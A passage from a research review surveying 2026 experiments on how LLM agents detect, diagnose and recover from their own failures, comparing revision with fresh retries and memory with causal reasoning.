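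Noticing the fault was only weakly linked to recovery. Among runs with the same type of fault, those in which the agent noticed it had about 1.5 times the odds of recovery. Part of that advantage seems to reflect differences between models, and it was no longer statistically significant once Kraishan took them into account. Across all fault types, agents that noticed the fault ended in the right state 55.6% of the time and those that missed it 55.7%. The advantage disappears in these overall rates because false values were the hardest faults to notice but among the least damaging to the final state. For example, an agent can misread a fuel level and give the user a wrong answer without changing anything in the environment.

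A missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery. Agents then reached the expected state in 39.9% of runs, compared with 63.3% agreement between two runs without faults. They nearly always detected that the tool was missing, but they had to find another way to do the task.

Kraishan also told two Claude Haiku 4.5 models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. They still detected only about 60% of false values. As with Opus and the transparent lid, a general instruction to check did little when the agent had no information about what to suspect. Kraishan's models date from 2025 or slightly earlier, though, and newer ones may notice more.

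*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) changed the wording of the error message. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the agent had made a mistake in its own call, such as a wrong unit or a missing field, the wording made little difference, and recovery stayed within four points of the rate with a generic error notice.

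When the agent lacked a permission or had reached a usage limit, telling it the cause was not enough, because it understood the problem but did not know what it could do about it. Agents told only the cause ended their turn without a repair in at least 89% of trials. For a missing permission, naming the login tool raised recovery to 53%, while the vaguer advice to re-authorize raised it only to 28%.

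Some messages told the agent to run a terminal command that did not solve the problem, and removing that advice raised recovery by 37.5 points on average. An experiment that gives an agent more and more information can therefore understate the agent's ability if a hint is wrong or doesn't suit its tools.

### Plans that a person rejects

Users often give an agent less information than any of these experiments do. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when someone simply rejects a plan. Its 43 tasks involve planning routes, staff schedules and similar operations. The agent's records leave out some facts that only an operator knows, such as that a driver has to be back by 10:00. The agent can ask questions before it submits a plan and can revise a rejected plan up to twice.

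The researchers scored each plan by its loss, where 0 is the best possible plan and 1 is a plan nobody could carry out. In the main tests, another model played the operator and imitated how people had answered in an earlier study. As a control, the agents also planned each task with all the facts available from the start.

| | Loss of the initial plan | Loss after revisions | Loss with every fact from the start |
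|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

Rejection helped every model, including GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked fewer than one question per task on average. But nearly all of GPT-6.1 Sol's improvement came on smaller problems. On 17 large ones, its loss fell only from 0.88 to 0.82 after revisions, compared with 0.07 when it had every fact. GPT-6.1 Sol could therefore solve these problems, and its difficulty was finding out which facts its plan had violated. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a loss of 0.59 on the same problems even when it had every fact, so asking better questions would not have been enough alone.

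People were less helpful than simulated users usually are. In sessions with 19 participants, 43% of replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary model simulating the user left it out 7% of the time. In tests with such simulated users, an agent may therefore appear to diagnose an error that the user had explained. The plans were also never carried out, so the agent could replace one without undoing anything.

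### Diagnosis notes against a plain second try

A hint has to help more than simply letting the agent try something different. *TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, using a detector built to recognize situations common in earlier failed runs. When the detector fired, the experiment saved the agent's files and conversation and continued from that point with three copies. One carried on as before, and another ran at a higher temperature, which makes a model's choices more varied. The third received a short note that pointed to the last error and the files involved and asked for one small change that fitted the evidence.

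| Share of problems solved | Unchanged | Higher temperature | Diagnosis note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 29.4% | 30.8% | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 48.0% | 52.6% | 49.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.7% | 48.1% | 45.6% |
| All three | 40.4% | 43.5% | 42.9% |

Overall, the note did no better than added randomness. Comparing the note only with the unchanged run might have led researchers to credit the diagnosis with a gain that added randomness would also have produced. The note seems to have worked better for Qwen, and randomness for the other two models, but with about 200 cases per model, these differences could be due to chance.

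The note used only information from the agent's own log, without the correct patch or the scoring tests, so its diagnosis could be wrong or too narrow. In one case, GLM-5.1 fixed a bug when it continued without the note. With the note, it focused on the one example in view, fixed that and broke three tests that had passed before.

A hint based on a more careful analysis of the failure can help an agent more than a plain request to retry. *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) compared a note that only asked for another attempt with hints about the final failure or the errors that had led to it. On difficult web searches, hints about the earlier errors helped more, because agents had to revisit their evidence as well as learn that the answer was wrong, but success rates remained low. On software problems, both kinds of hint helped slightly, and limiting the hints to the errors that seemed most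 worth repairing made results worse.

### Where recovery breaks down, and for which models

An agent can fail to fix a problem even when it is given an accurate diagnosis. *Debugging the Debuggers* (2026) tested PROBE, a system that analyzes a failed software run and guides the next attempt. PROBE's diagnosis matched the cause identified by independent reviewers in 168 of 257 cases, but the agent solved only 56. At least 112 of the 168 correct diagnoses, or two thirds, therefore did not lead to a solution. The gap between diagnosis and recovery was widest when the agent had left its workspace or workflow in a bad state. PROBE diagnosed 35 of 42 such cases correctly, but agents recovered in only six.

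*Fine-MFA* (2026) describes two ways this can happen. In a household simulation, an agent was supposed to move a plum but had picked up a plate. After learning of that mistake, it moved the plate again and stopped without touching the plum. Another agent had kept looking for a can in the wrong place. It used the diagnosis to find the can, but then put it in a drawer, although the task called for a counter.

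When the strongest models know they have failed and have the skill to carry out the repair, their main obstacle is locating the cause. The best evidence for this is Opus 5.5's performance in LEAF. GPT-6.1 Sol's results on large planning problems also support it, and GPT-6 Astra's partly do. Weaker models such as Sonnet 5.5 have trouble with both diagnosis and execution, and the open-weight models in the desktop study usually couldn't finish the task even when they knew where the error was.

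Repair matters more in software and other work where a failed attempt leaves things in a bad state. LEAF's experiment with hints reset the scene, so the agent had nothing to repair. Its 93% recovery rate for Opus therefore probably overstates what a diagnosis alone would achieve in the Lisbon example, where the agent would still have to deal with the hotel.

Failure to notice a problem seldom prevents recovery when a tool returns an explicit error. It becomes an obstacle when the result looks normal, and LEAF suggests that this is still true of the strongest models. Opus and Astra often saw the sign of trouble but did not treat it as a failure, and they rarely restored finished work that they had undone.

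## Experiments that compare revising with deciding afresh

An agent might succeed on 65% of its first attempts at a set of tasks but on only 26% of its attempts to fix the failures. This gap doesn't by itself show that revising is harder than deciding for the first time, because an agent that is equally good at both could produce the same figures.

Suppose that 60% of the tasks are easy, and the agent completes each with a probability of 95%. The other 40% are hard, and it completes each with a probability of 20%. For 1,000 tasks, the expected results are:

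| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Successes at the first attempt | 570 | 80 | 650 (65%) |
| Failures | 30 | 320 | 350 |
| Successes when a fresh copy retries the failures | 28.5 | 64 | 92.5 (26%) |

Hard tasks make up 91% of the failures, a much larger share than in the original set. This selection effect explains the drop from 65% to 26%. Revising can't be the cause, because the fresh copy has not seen the first attempt. To find out whether revising is harder, researchers have to compare it with memory-free retries of the same failures.

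The effect also distorts comparisons between models. A model that never failed an easy task but was no better at hard ones would succeed on 68% of first attempts and only 20% of retries. It would look worse at recovery, even though it was at least as good at every task. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) had ten models extend a Python program step by step, with one chance to correct each failure. How far a model got was only partly correlated with how often it recovered, and some smaller models recovered well. But models that fail at different steps are correcting different problems, so their recovery rates are hard to compare. Selection can also make results look better, and may have contributed to StoryBench's rise in first-try accuracy without feedback.

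The selection effect is large in practice. *FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, on the 500 software problems of SWE-bench Verified. After a failure, the agent restarted from the original code. It either had no memory of the first attempt or saw its failed patch and the test output.

| Version of the model | First attempt, all problems | Memory-free retry of failures | Retry with failed patch and test output |
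|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.9% | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 38.9% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Trained to recover | 41.7% | 17.0% | 19.0% |

The original model's success rate fell by 16.3 percentage points between the first attempt and the informed retry. The memory-free retries show that 14.2 of those points are unrelated to seeing the failure, so revising accounts for about 2 points.

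### Retrying with and without the failed attempt

For the two versions without recovery training, seeing the failure lowered the success rate of retries by 2 to 3 points. Either difference alone could be due to chance. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) found larger differences on short programming tasks, using three sizes of the Qwen2.5-Coder model. Each model had up to eight retries after a failed first attempt.

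| Share of 378 tasks solved | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Memory-free retries | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Retries with the failed program and a notice that it was wrong | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| The failed program and the test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure first | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

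The smallest model improved by 18 points with memory-free retries but by only 12 points with test output (the difference between the first and fourth rows), so showing it the failure made it do worse than retrying without memory. The test output didn't help measurably more than just saying that the program was wrong.

When the models could see their failed program, they wrote nearly the same one again in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they couldn't. Verma calls this anchoring. Prompt length doesn't seem to be the cause, because adding two solved programs for other tasks made no detectable difference.

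Anchoring did less harm when a model's first attempts were better. Seeing the failed program lowered the final success rate by 13.8 points in a DeepSeek model that initially solved 20% of tasks, but by 1.9 points in the largest Qwen model, which initially solved 71%. Verma's explanation is that a better model's failed program is a better starting point for edits. The pattern comes from only six small model configurations, but it suggests that anchoring may do little harm in much stronger models.

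Editing an old attempt can fix far fewer failures than writing a new one. Aphale and Singh (2026), in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*, had a small model write programs for a simulated robot arm that lifts and stacks cubes. They allowed five retries for each of 252 failures, resetting the scene before each retry. Retries with no memory of earlier attempts fixed 68.3% of the failures. The model fixed 21.4% when it had to edit its old program using advice about the failure, and 85.3% when it received the same kind of advice but wrote a new program without seeing the old one. The prompts for editing and for writing afresh also differed in their instructions, so the experiment doesn't show whether seeing the old program or being asked to edit it lowered the success rate.

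### How people and models revise an answer

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same task, in which they answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and could keep or change it. One set of questions was about the rating that went with a film review, another about which line of reasoning had led to a given answer in mathematics, and a third about the order of events. People and models revisited both right and wrong answers, so the selection effect does not arise.

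| First answer → second answer | Film ratings, squared error (lower is better) | Mathematics, correct | Order of events, correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, on average | 2.43 → 2.00 | 83.0% → 88.0% | 38.2% → 40.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.59 → 2.06 | 82.9% → 81.5% | 53.6% → 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1.76 → 2.02 | 80.1% → 78.7% | 52.8% → 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.79 → 1.94 | 94.8% → 95.3% | 53.6% → 52.0% |
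| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.01 → 2.24 | 77.6% → 77.5% | 49.2% → 48.4% |
| Mistral Large | 1.76 → 1.86 | 75.0% → 74.3% | 45.6% → 46.4% |

People improved on all three sets. Models barely changed on two of them and got worse at film ratings.

The models also answered the questions without seeing their first answers, and the researchers repeated both versions ten times. On film ratings, every model did significantly worse when it saw its earlier answer. In mathematics, four of the five did about equally well either way, and Claude did slightly worse with its earlier answer (80.9% rather than 82.9%). On the order of events, Claude did significantly better with its earlier answer (54.8% rather than 53.0%), although the paper states that seeing the earlier answer never produced a significant gain.

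The evidence on people is weaker because the study had no matching control for them. Some of their improvement may have come from spending more time on each question. They also started with larger errors on film ratings than any of the models, which left them more room to improve.

The prompt also made the models look worse by presenting the earlier answer as another person's and asking them to agree or disagree. When a different prompt told models to change a film rating only if they found a specific error, they made far fewer changes and did less damage, but still some.

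In mathematics, the models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they had some ability to detect their mistakes, but they had difficulty finding better answers. When the researchers told them that an answer was wrong, DeepSeek-R1 found the right one 41% of the time, Claude 37%, GPT-4o 33%, and Mistral and Llama about 17%. Each question had four options, so a random guess among the other three would be right 33% of the time. Mistral and Llama did worse than that, so they must often have kept the rejected answer or moved to another attractive wrong one. Ruling out one option did not make the next choice easier for these two models, although theory suggests it should when there are only a few options.

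All five models date from 2024 or early 2025. Tao and colleagues also tested the later GPT-5.2 on the mathematics questions, and its accuracy fell from 84.2% to 83.1% on the second pass.

### Errors left in the history

Models may revise poorly because a record full of mistakes misleads them, whatever they are trying to do next. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that requires no planning. A model receives a dictionary that gives each word a number. Each turn, it gets one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one mistake does not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

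The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model is trained to predict likely continuations of a text, and the likely continuation of a series of wrong sums may be another wrong sum.

Larger models were more accurate over long histories. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters had nearly perfect accuracy at turn 100. But they still showed self-conditioning, since errors in the history lowered their accuracy. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

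That result is encouraging for current agents, most of which use reasoning models, but it may not carry over to recovery. The reasoning models did not refer to their earlier answers. Ignoring old answers works well for a sum, which the model can recompute, but the Lisbon agent can't ignore its earlier bookings because it has to change some of them.

Keeping only the most recent turns in the history also reduced self-conditioning in ordinary models. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn was less reliable. It helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context window sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking.

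Sinha and colleagues then read records of failed agent runs and looked for cases where earlier mistakes seemed to have led to later ones. They estimate that this happened in about 20% of failures on general assistant tasks, 33% on web shopping tasks and 48% on simulated household tasks. These estimates are judgments from reading the records, so they don't establish that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

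*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), from Letta, a company that builds agents, describes a more realistic test. Letta had a weak model, GPT-4o mini, attempt tasks in a computer terminal and kept the runs that failed. Five stronger models then took over where each failed run had ended. These models had averaged 26.3% on the original tasks from a clean start, but averaged 11.2% when they took over a failed run.

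Selection explains some of that drop, because the tasks that GPT-4o mini could solve were no longer in the set. It is unlikely to explain all of it. Suppose GPT-4o mini had solved 17% of the tasks and the stronger models had solved all of those as well. Their average on the remaining tasks would have been

(26.3 − 17) ÷ (100 − 17) = 11.2%.

So GPT-4o mini would have needed to score at least 17% for selection to account for the whole drop. That seems too high, given that GPT-5 scored only 20.2% from a clean start.

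Letta also varied what the new agent inherited. Starting with the files and settings left by the failed run lowered performance even when the agent was told nothing about that run. Adding a summary of the earlier actions lowered it further, and the full record lowered it most. Letta calls the harmful leftovers of a failure "context pollution". This comparison is more informative than the overall drop because all three versions came from the same failed runs.

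The ranking of the models also changed. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest from a clean start, at 34.8%, but came third at recovery, where GPT-5 came first. *Recovery-Bench* concludes in its workshop abstract that resistance to context pollution is a distinct measure of a model. That may be right, but the models might also rank differently on hard tasks than on the full set. Clean runs on only the tasks that GPT-4o mini had failed would show whether they do.

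### Attachment to an earlier answer

A model might also favor a decision because it made that decision itself. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) ran the clearest test of how a model's own wrong answer affects its later answers, in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*. They asked four open-weight models difficult questions without sources and collected the wrong answers. Each model then got the same questions again, with passages from documents that contained the right answer. In one version the conversation included the model's earlier answer, stated with confidence, and in another it did not. In a third, a user insisted that the wrong answer was right and asked the model to confirm it.

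| Change in accuracy, in percentage points | Own earlier answer present | User insists on it |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −16.1 | −32.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.1 | −2.4 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 0.0 | −3.5 |

Each comparison uses the same questions and passages, so the choice of material cannot explain the losses in accuracy. Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 57.2% even though the prompt contained the right answer. The other three models were almost unaffected by their own earlier answers, so attachment to an earlier answer is far from universal, at least when the model has good evidence.

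Nemotron repeated its earlier wrong answer in 7.5% of cases when it had called the answer a guess, and in 27.5% when it had stated it as fact. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, gpt-oss lost accuracy more by declining to answer than by repeating the error.

An earlier answer has more influence when the evidence doesn't settle the question. In 383 cases, Gemma declined to answer after reading passages that were on the topic but did not contain the answer. When the conversation also included its earlier, wrong answer, it repeated that answer in 160 of those cases.

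When Pagadala and colleagues let two of the models search for evidence themselves, other problems became more important. Even when the page with the answer was the top result of the first search, the agents opened a source containing the decisive passage in fewer than half the runs. Nemotron sometimes failed with the passage already in its context. In 19 of 51 such runs, it kept searching until it reached its limit and returned no answer. An evaluator who saw only the final results might blame attachment for failures that came from poor reading or from failing to stop searching.

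*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) gives more direct evidence of attachment to earlier answers. Models answered a question, received advice and answered again. They changed their answers in 17.2% of cases when they could see their first answer and in 33.2% when they could not. The lower rate is a fault only when the first answer is wrong and the advice is good, because a change can also make an answer worse.

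A model can persist with a diagnosis as well as with an answer. Zhao and colleagues found that when coding agents failed to recover, they often made one plausible repair after another, all aimed at the wrong cause. They suggest that an agent should reconsider its diagnosis once it has spent much longer on repairs than a successful recovery usually takes.

None of these experiments shows that it matters whether a model wrote the failed attempt itself. Verma's models saw their own failed programs but never another model's failed program for the same task. The agents in Letta's test did worse when they saw a record someone else had produced. A wrong attempt in the context may lead a model to make similar attempts regardless of who wrote it. An experiment could test this by showing a model the same wrong answer twice, with identical wording, once as its own and once as another model's.

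### Redoing later steps and keeping earlier ones

Revision might also be harder because the agent has to redo everything that depended on the old decision. Most of the experiments above can't test this explanation, because the coding and robot studies restored the original state before each retry, and a person or model revising a single answer has no later steps to repair. The best evidence is Letta's finding that agents did worse in a damaged environment even when they knew nothing about the run that damaged it. Some of the difficulty therefore comes from the environment, and clearing the agent's memory would not remove it.

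But starting over also discards the decisions that were right. Bang and colleagues measured the effect of this with EvoCUA-32B, an agent that operates a desktop computer. They took tasks it had failed and had another model find the step where each run first went wrong. The agent then restarted from the beginning or resumed from one of three later points: the step just before the error, a randomly chosen earlier step, or a step that a model had picked. For the same number of retries, resuming from any of the three led to more successes than starting over. The advantage was greatest when the agent had few retries, since repeated restarts eventually succeed by luck.

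This is some of the best evidence that going back can beat a fresh attempt, and it compares the two on the same failed tasks. However, the researchers restored the computer to its earlier state for the agent. When EvoCUA had to deal with an error itself, without instructions to go back, it restored the earlier state less than 1% of the time on average. Choosing a good point to return to would therefore help this agent only if something else restored the state.

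In many real tasks, including the Lisbon trip, a truly fresh attempt isn't available for comparison because the effects of the first one remain.

### What a failure adds

An agent that retries without memory of its first attempt can't be misled by that history, but it also loses whatever it could have learned from the failure. Liufu and colleagues separated these two effects by varying what the version of the agent trained to recover could see on its second attempt.

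| What the agent saw from the failed attempt | Failures fixed |
|---|---|
| Only the failed patch | 15.7% |
| Nothing | 17.0% |
| The failed patch and the test output | 19.0% |
| Only the test output | 20.4% |

The differences are only a few points, but the order makes sense because test output contains evidence about what the code must do, while the failed patch mostly shows an approach that didn't work. An agent may do best by keeping the evidence from a failure and dropping the attempt. The benefit appeared only in the version trained to recover, since the other two did better with no memory. That may also explain why test output did so little for the untrained models in Verma's experiment.

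Information given after a failure can help even when it is unrelated to that failure. In the robot experiment, advice matched to the failure raised the share of failures fixed from 68.3% to 85.3%. Advice written for a different kind of failure raised it to 86.1%, and so did one fixed set of instructions for each task. Aphale and Singh then gave the model the fixed instructions from the start on 700 new scenes, in a slightly reworded prompt, and first-attempt success rose from 19.3% to 36.9%. The model seems to have needed general guidance about the task, which would have helped it decide well the first time.

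The guidance also had to be right. In one task, the robot had to hold a nut by its rim, but the advice told it to grasp objects at the center. Agents with this advice fixed 82.5% of their failures, while agents that retried without memory fixed 97.5%.

In LEAF's robot tasks, by contrast, frontier models did better when they kept the history of earlier attempts than when they retried without memory, apparently because the failures revealed physical facts that a fresh copy would have had to rediscover. The failed programs in Verma's experiment contained much less new information, and the models there were far weaker. No experiment has yet compared retries with and without history in a frontier model when one of its own earlier decisions caused the failure and the later steps remain in place. The evidence that revising is inherently harder than deciding afresh therefore comes mainly from small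 or older models, and it has exceptions even among those.

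## Experiments that separate memory from causal reasoning

Suppose the Lisbon agent sees that the only available flight lands on June 11 and attributes the problem to its flight search. Its harness may have shortened the history and removed the hotel booking, or the booking may still be there but the agent doesn't connect its dates with the flight. The mistake looks the same either way, but a better memory would help only if the booking is missing. Otherwise, the agent needs to reason better about the booking's consequences.

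Few tests can distinguish failures of memory from failures of causal reasoning. *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a standard evaluation doesn't show whether an agent failed because it lacked a memory, retrieved the wrong one, or had irrelevant or harmful memories in its context. The "hard" choices in StoryBench test recall and inference together. Xie and colleagues used memory-free retries as controls, but these remove both the facts and the agent's reasoning about them.

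Retrieving the right memory doesn't guarantee that a model will use it. In an example from *MemFail* (2026), a memory system had stored that a man named Marek gives his carved wooden coin only to friends of at least seven years. When asked about a friendship that met this condition, the model quoted this memory but still hedged its answer.

Memory can also depend on causal reasoning. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) observes that searching for similar records finds those that resemble the current problem rather than those that show its cause. The record of the cause may be much earlier and worded differently. In the Lisbon example, a search for "no seats" would bring up the other flight searches rather than the hotel booking. The agent may need some idea of the cause before it can find the record that would confirm it.

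### Why adding one aid at a time can mislead

Researchers can test the two explanations by giving the agent two kinds of help. They can restate the facts of its earlier decisions, which makes up for a poor memory, or they can tell it which decisions depended on which, which does some of the causal reasoning for it. Suppose an agent recovers at these rates (the figures are invented):

| | Links not given | Links given |
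|---|---|---|
| Facts not restated | 20% | 45% |
| Facts restated | 30% | 80% |

Restating the facts and giving the links together raise the recovery rate by 60 points. If the researchers restate the facts first, the rate rises by 10 points, and adding the links raises it by another 50. If they give the links first, the rate rises by 25 points, and restating the facts raises it by another 35. They therefore credit memory with either 10 or 35 points, depending only on the order.

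The difference arises because 25 of the 60 points appear only when the agent has both aids:

80 − 30 − 45 + 20 = 25.

That is plausible for an agent with a shortened history, because knowing that step 3 depended on step 2 is of little use if the agent no longer knows what it did at step 2. The Shapley value averages the two orders, which would give 22.5 points for memory and 37.5 for the links, but these averages don't show that many of the recoveries need both.

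A study that adds the aids in only one order can't detect this. It needs all four conditions.

### Replacing a long record with its dependency graph

*RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026) tested models on 24 long case files from criminal, medical and financial investigations. A program built each case as a graph of events, evidence and conclusions, with a link wherever one item depended on another, and computed the correct answers from the graph. A language model then wrote the case up as a log of dated entries, 50,000 to 100,000 tokens long. The researchers could therefore give a model the true graph instead of the log, so that the model didn't have to find the evidence in prose or infer the links.

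In one case, a detective smudges the fingerprints on a coffee mug while collecting it, and the model has to say which conclusion no longer holds. The fingerprint match is no longer valid, but the cyanide finding still holds because it came from a chemical test. Similarly, an agent that changes the Lisbon hotel dates has to work out which booking the change affects, the airport car or the museum ticket.

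None of the 16 systems that worked from the log answered more than 22.4% of the questions correctly. With the graph, the better of two models reached 54.6%. But the graph changed the format of the evidence and also made it easier to find, so the researchers varied these separately. The table gives the average accuracy of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| | Whole case | Only the relevant entries |
|---|---|---|
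| Log in prose | 17.8% | 38.4% |
| Structured data | 54.2% | 58.9% |

Removing the irrelevant entries raised accuracy by 20.6 points when the evidence was in prose but by only 4.7 points when it was in structured form. The gain attributed to finding the evidence again therefore depends on which aid is added first. Each aid made the other less useful, whereas in the invented example each made the other more useful. This is presumably because a model that can follow explicit links needs less help finding the relevant entries.

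With both aids, the models still got 41.1% of the questions wrong, and neither a failure to find the evidence nor difficulty reading prose can explain those errors. The 20.5-point gain from structuring the relevant entries is harder to interpret, because structured data can make links explicit but may also be easier to read. Stating the links in ordinary sentences within the log would separate these effects.

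Longer chains were harder even with the graph. On questions about the path from one piece of evidence to another, accuracy fell from 100% for chains of three or four steps to 50% for chains of ten, though not steadily. The links were in the prompt, so the model had not lost them, but it may have overlooked some because the graph was even longer than the log.

The graph also raised the best accuracy from 18.2% to 81.8% on questions about which conclusions survive a change, such as the one about the mug, but only from 23.5% to 41.2% on counterfactual questions. One counterfactual question was whether a detective would still have written certain notes if the contamination had come to light two days earlier. Finding a decisive error requires similar reasoning. Student volunteers also found these questions hard, answering 4 of 10 correctly when given the relevant entries along with some misleading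 ones.

RECON gives good evidence that models have difficulty with dependencies even when nothing is missing from memory. But the two models in the graph experiment date from 2025, and they read someone else's case rather than looking for their own mistake.

### Choosing the next action and naming its cause

*EMBER-Bench* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on videos of people doing household tasks. Something often goes wrong, such as an arm knocking a clean apple off a table or another person moving an object. At 151 points, the researchers paused the video and asked a model two questions. One was what the person should do next. For the other, they gave the model the right action and asked which earlier clip showed the event that made it necessary. Each question had four options.

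Overall, the 16 models tested chose the right action 33.9% of the time and named the right event 48.7% of the time. They were no more likely to choose the right action when they had named the right event (33.6%) than when they had not (34.2%).

Random guesses are right a quarter of the time, so guessing could make a real link between knowing the cause and knowing the right action look weaker, but it probably wouldn't hide a strong one. Suppose models knew the right action only when they also knew the cause, and guessed whenever they didn't know an answer. At these overall scores, they would choose the right action about 43% of the time after naming the right event and 25% of the time after naming a wrong one. That is a difference of 18 points, but the study's margin of error allows for at most about 6.

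The question about the cause named the action, so a model could match "pick up the apple" to the clip with a falling apple without causal reasoning. An agent looking for the source of a failure has no such clue. The result therefore doesn't prove that models understood the cause but failed to act on it.

In another experiment, the researchers gave six models written information along with the video. One version had a log of completed actions. Another had the same log plus notes on the cause and consequence of each mishap.

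| Right next action | Video only | With action log | With log and notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 49.7% | 53.0% | 72.8% |
| Average of six models | 36.1% | 37.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.5 122B | 30.5% | 33.1% | 37.1% |

A record of past actions was evidently not enough for these models. On average, the log added only 1.6 points, and the notes added another 13.0. The notes helped more when the person had to change plan (18.5 points) than when the plan stayed the same (8.1 points).

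Cai and colleagues never tested the notes without the log, so one of the four conditions is missing. The notes contained facts as well as causal links. In one example, the log records the arm hitting the apple, but only the note records the apple rolling onto the ground. A model that missed the fall in the video would get it from the note. Some of the 13 points may therefore come from help with perception and memory.

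Changing the prompt gave clearer evidence about reasoning, because the new prompt added no facts. The researchers asked models to state briefly whether an earlier event had disrupted the task and whether its effects still mattered, and then to choose. Gemini's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 55.0%, so for some decisions it already had the information but hadn't used it. Two Qwen models showed no clear change.

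Cai and colleagues also turned off the models' extended reasoning where they could and otherwise set it to the lowest level. Models that reason at length by default might do some of this checking without a special prompt, so the scores probably understate what these models can do.

### Long delays and long chains

Time can pass between a mistake and its consequences even when the causal chain is short. *From Trace to Fix* (Huang and Lim, 2026) introduces LongH-Debug, a benchmark that records the delay and the length of the chain separately. Feedback delay is the number of decisions between the decisive event and the first visible evidence of its consequence. Dependency depth is the number of links between that event and the requirement it leaves unmet.

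In the Lisbon trace, the hotel booking at step 2 causes no visible trouble until step 9, so the delay is six decisions. But the depth is one, because the booking directly conflicts with the flight. If the agent had timed the airport car from the hotel booking and a dinner reservation from the car, and the visible problem were the dinner reservation, the depth would be two.

One of the paper's examples combines a long delay with a short causal chain. Early in a run of 97 tool calls, an ordinary database read deleted a log containing the only copy of six records. The command succeeded, so the agent saw no error. It later rebuilt the log and deleted it again with the same read. It did not describe the mechanism until step 95, shortly before it ran out of time.

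Varying delay and depth independently would be a good way to separate memory from causal reasoning, since a long delay mainly strains memory and a deep causal chain mainly strains reasoning. Huang and Lim planned to report accuracy for each combination of delay and depth, but their paper gives only targets, with no measured values. They also planned to collect 1,500 failed runs but had not yet done so.

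Huang and Lim report results for 200 failed runs. A direct prompt ranked the decisive event first in 42.0% of them, and adding information about the state of the task as plain text raised this only to 43.0%. Their method, TRACE, which organizes the history around unmet requirements and the events linked to them, reached 68.0%. This fits with EMBER-Bench, where organized causal information helped more than extra facts. However, TRACE also uses different instructions, and Huang and Lim have not measured the intermediate versions that would show which change mattered.

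Huang and Lim completed a two-by-two experiment on 60 tasks, but it tested methods for locating and repairing errors, not memory and causal reasoning. Agents recovered in 31.7% of tasks with neither method, 43.3% with only the locating method, 45.0% with only the repair method, and 66.7% with both. The locating method therefore added about 12 points on its own and 22 when combined with the repair method. That 10-point difference amounts to six tasks, which could easily be due to chance.

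*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results by depth. Its benchmark, StateChangeBench, has 50 short cases in which a fact changes and the system has to find everything that no longer holds. In the paper's example, a user is free on Friday afternoon, so the agent concludes that a 3 p.m. review is possible and prepares to schedule it. The user then mentions a flight that afternoon. The message doesn't mention the review, but the agent should no longer schedule it.

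The researchers also built StateGraph, a memory system that stores dependencies between facts. For each possible link, a model judges whether the later conclusion would still hold if the earlier fact were false. When a fact changes, StateGraph follows the links to the conclusions that depend on it, but keeps any that have other support. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of affected conclusions a system found with the share of its answers that were right.

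| Links from the changed fact | 1 | 2 | 3 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with the full history | 72.5 | 57.8 | 42.6 |
| StateGraph | 82.7 | 79.3 | 75.1 |

The model had the full history in its context, so missing information can't explain why its score fell. Removing the part of StateGraph that follows links onward cut its score at the deepest level from 75.1 to 17.9. Without the check on each link, StateGraph discarded 19.0% of the conclusions it should have kept, compared with 5.2% for the full system.

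The sample of 15 cases at each of the first two levels and 10 at the deepest is too small to establish how quickly performance falls with depth. The researchers wrote the cases themselves and ran no significance tests, and their records don't show how many times they ran each system. They also left out the results on whether agents then took the right action.

StateChangeBench tests reasoning forward from a known change to its consequences. An agent needs that skill to decide what to redo, but finding the decisive error requires reasoning backward from a failure.

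### When an error survives in memory

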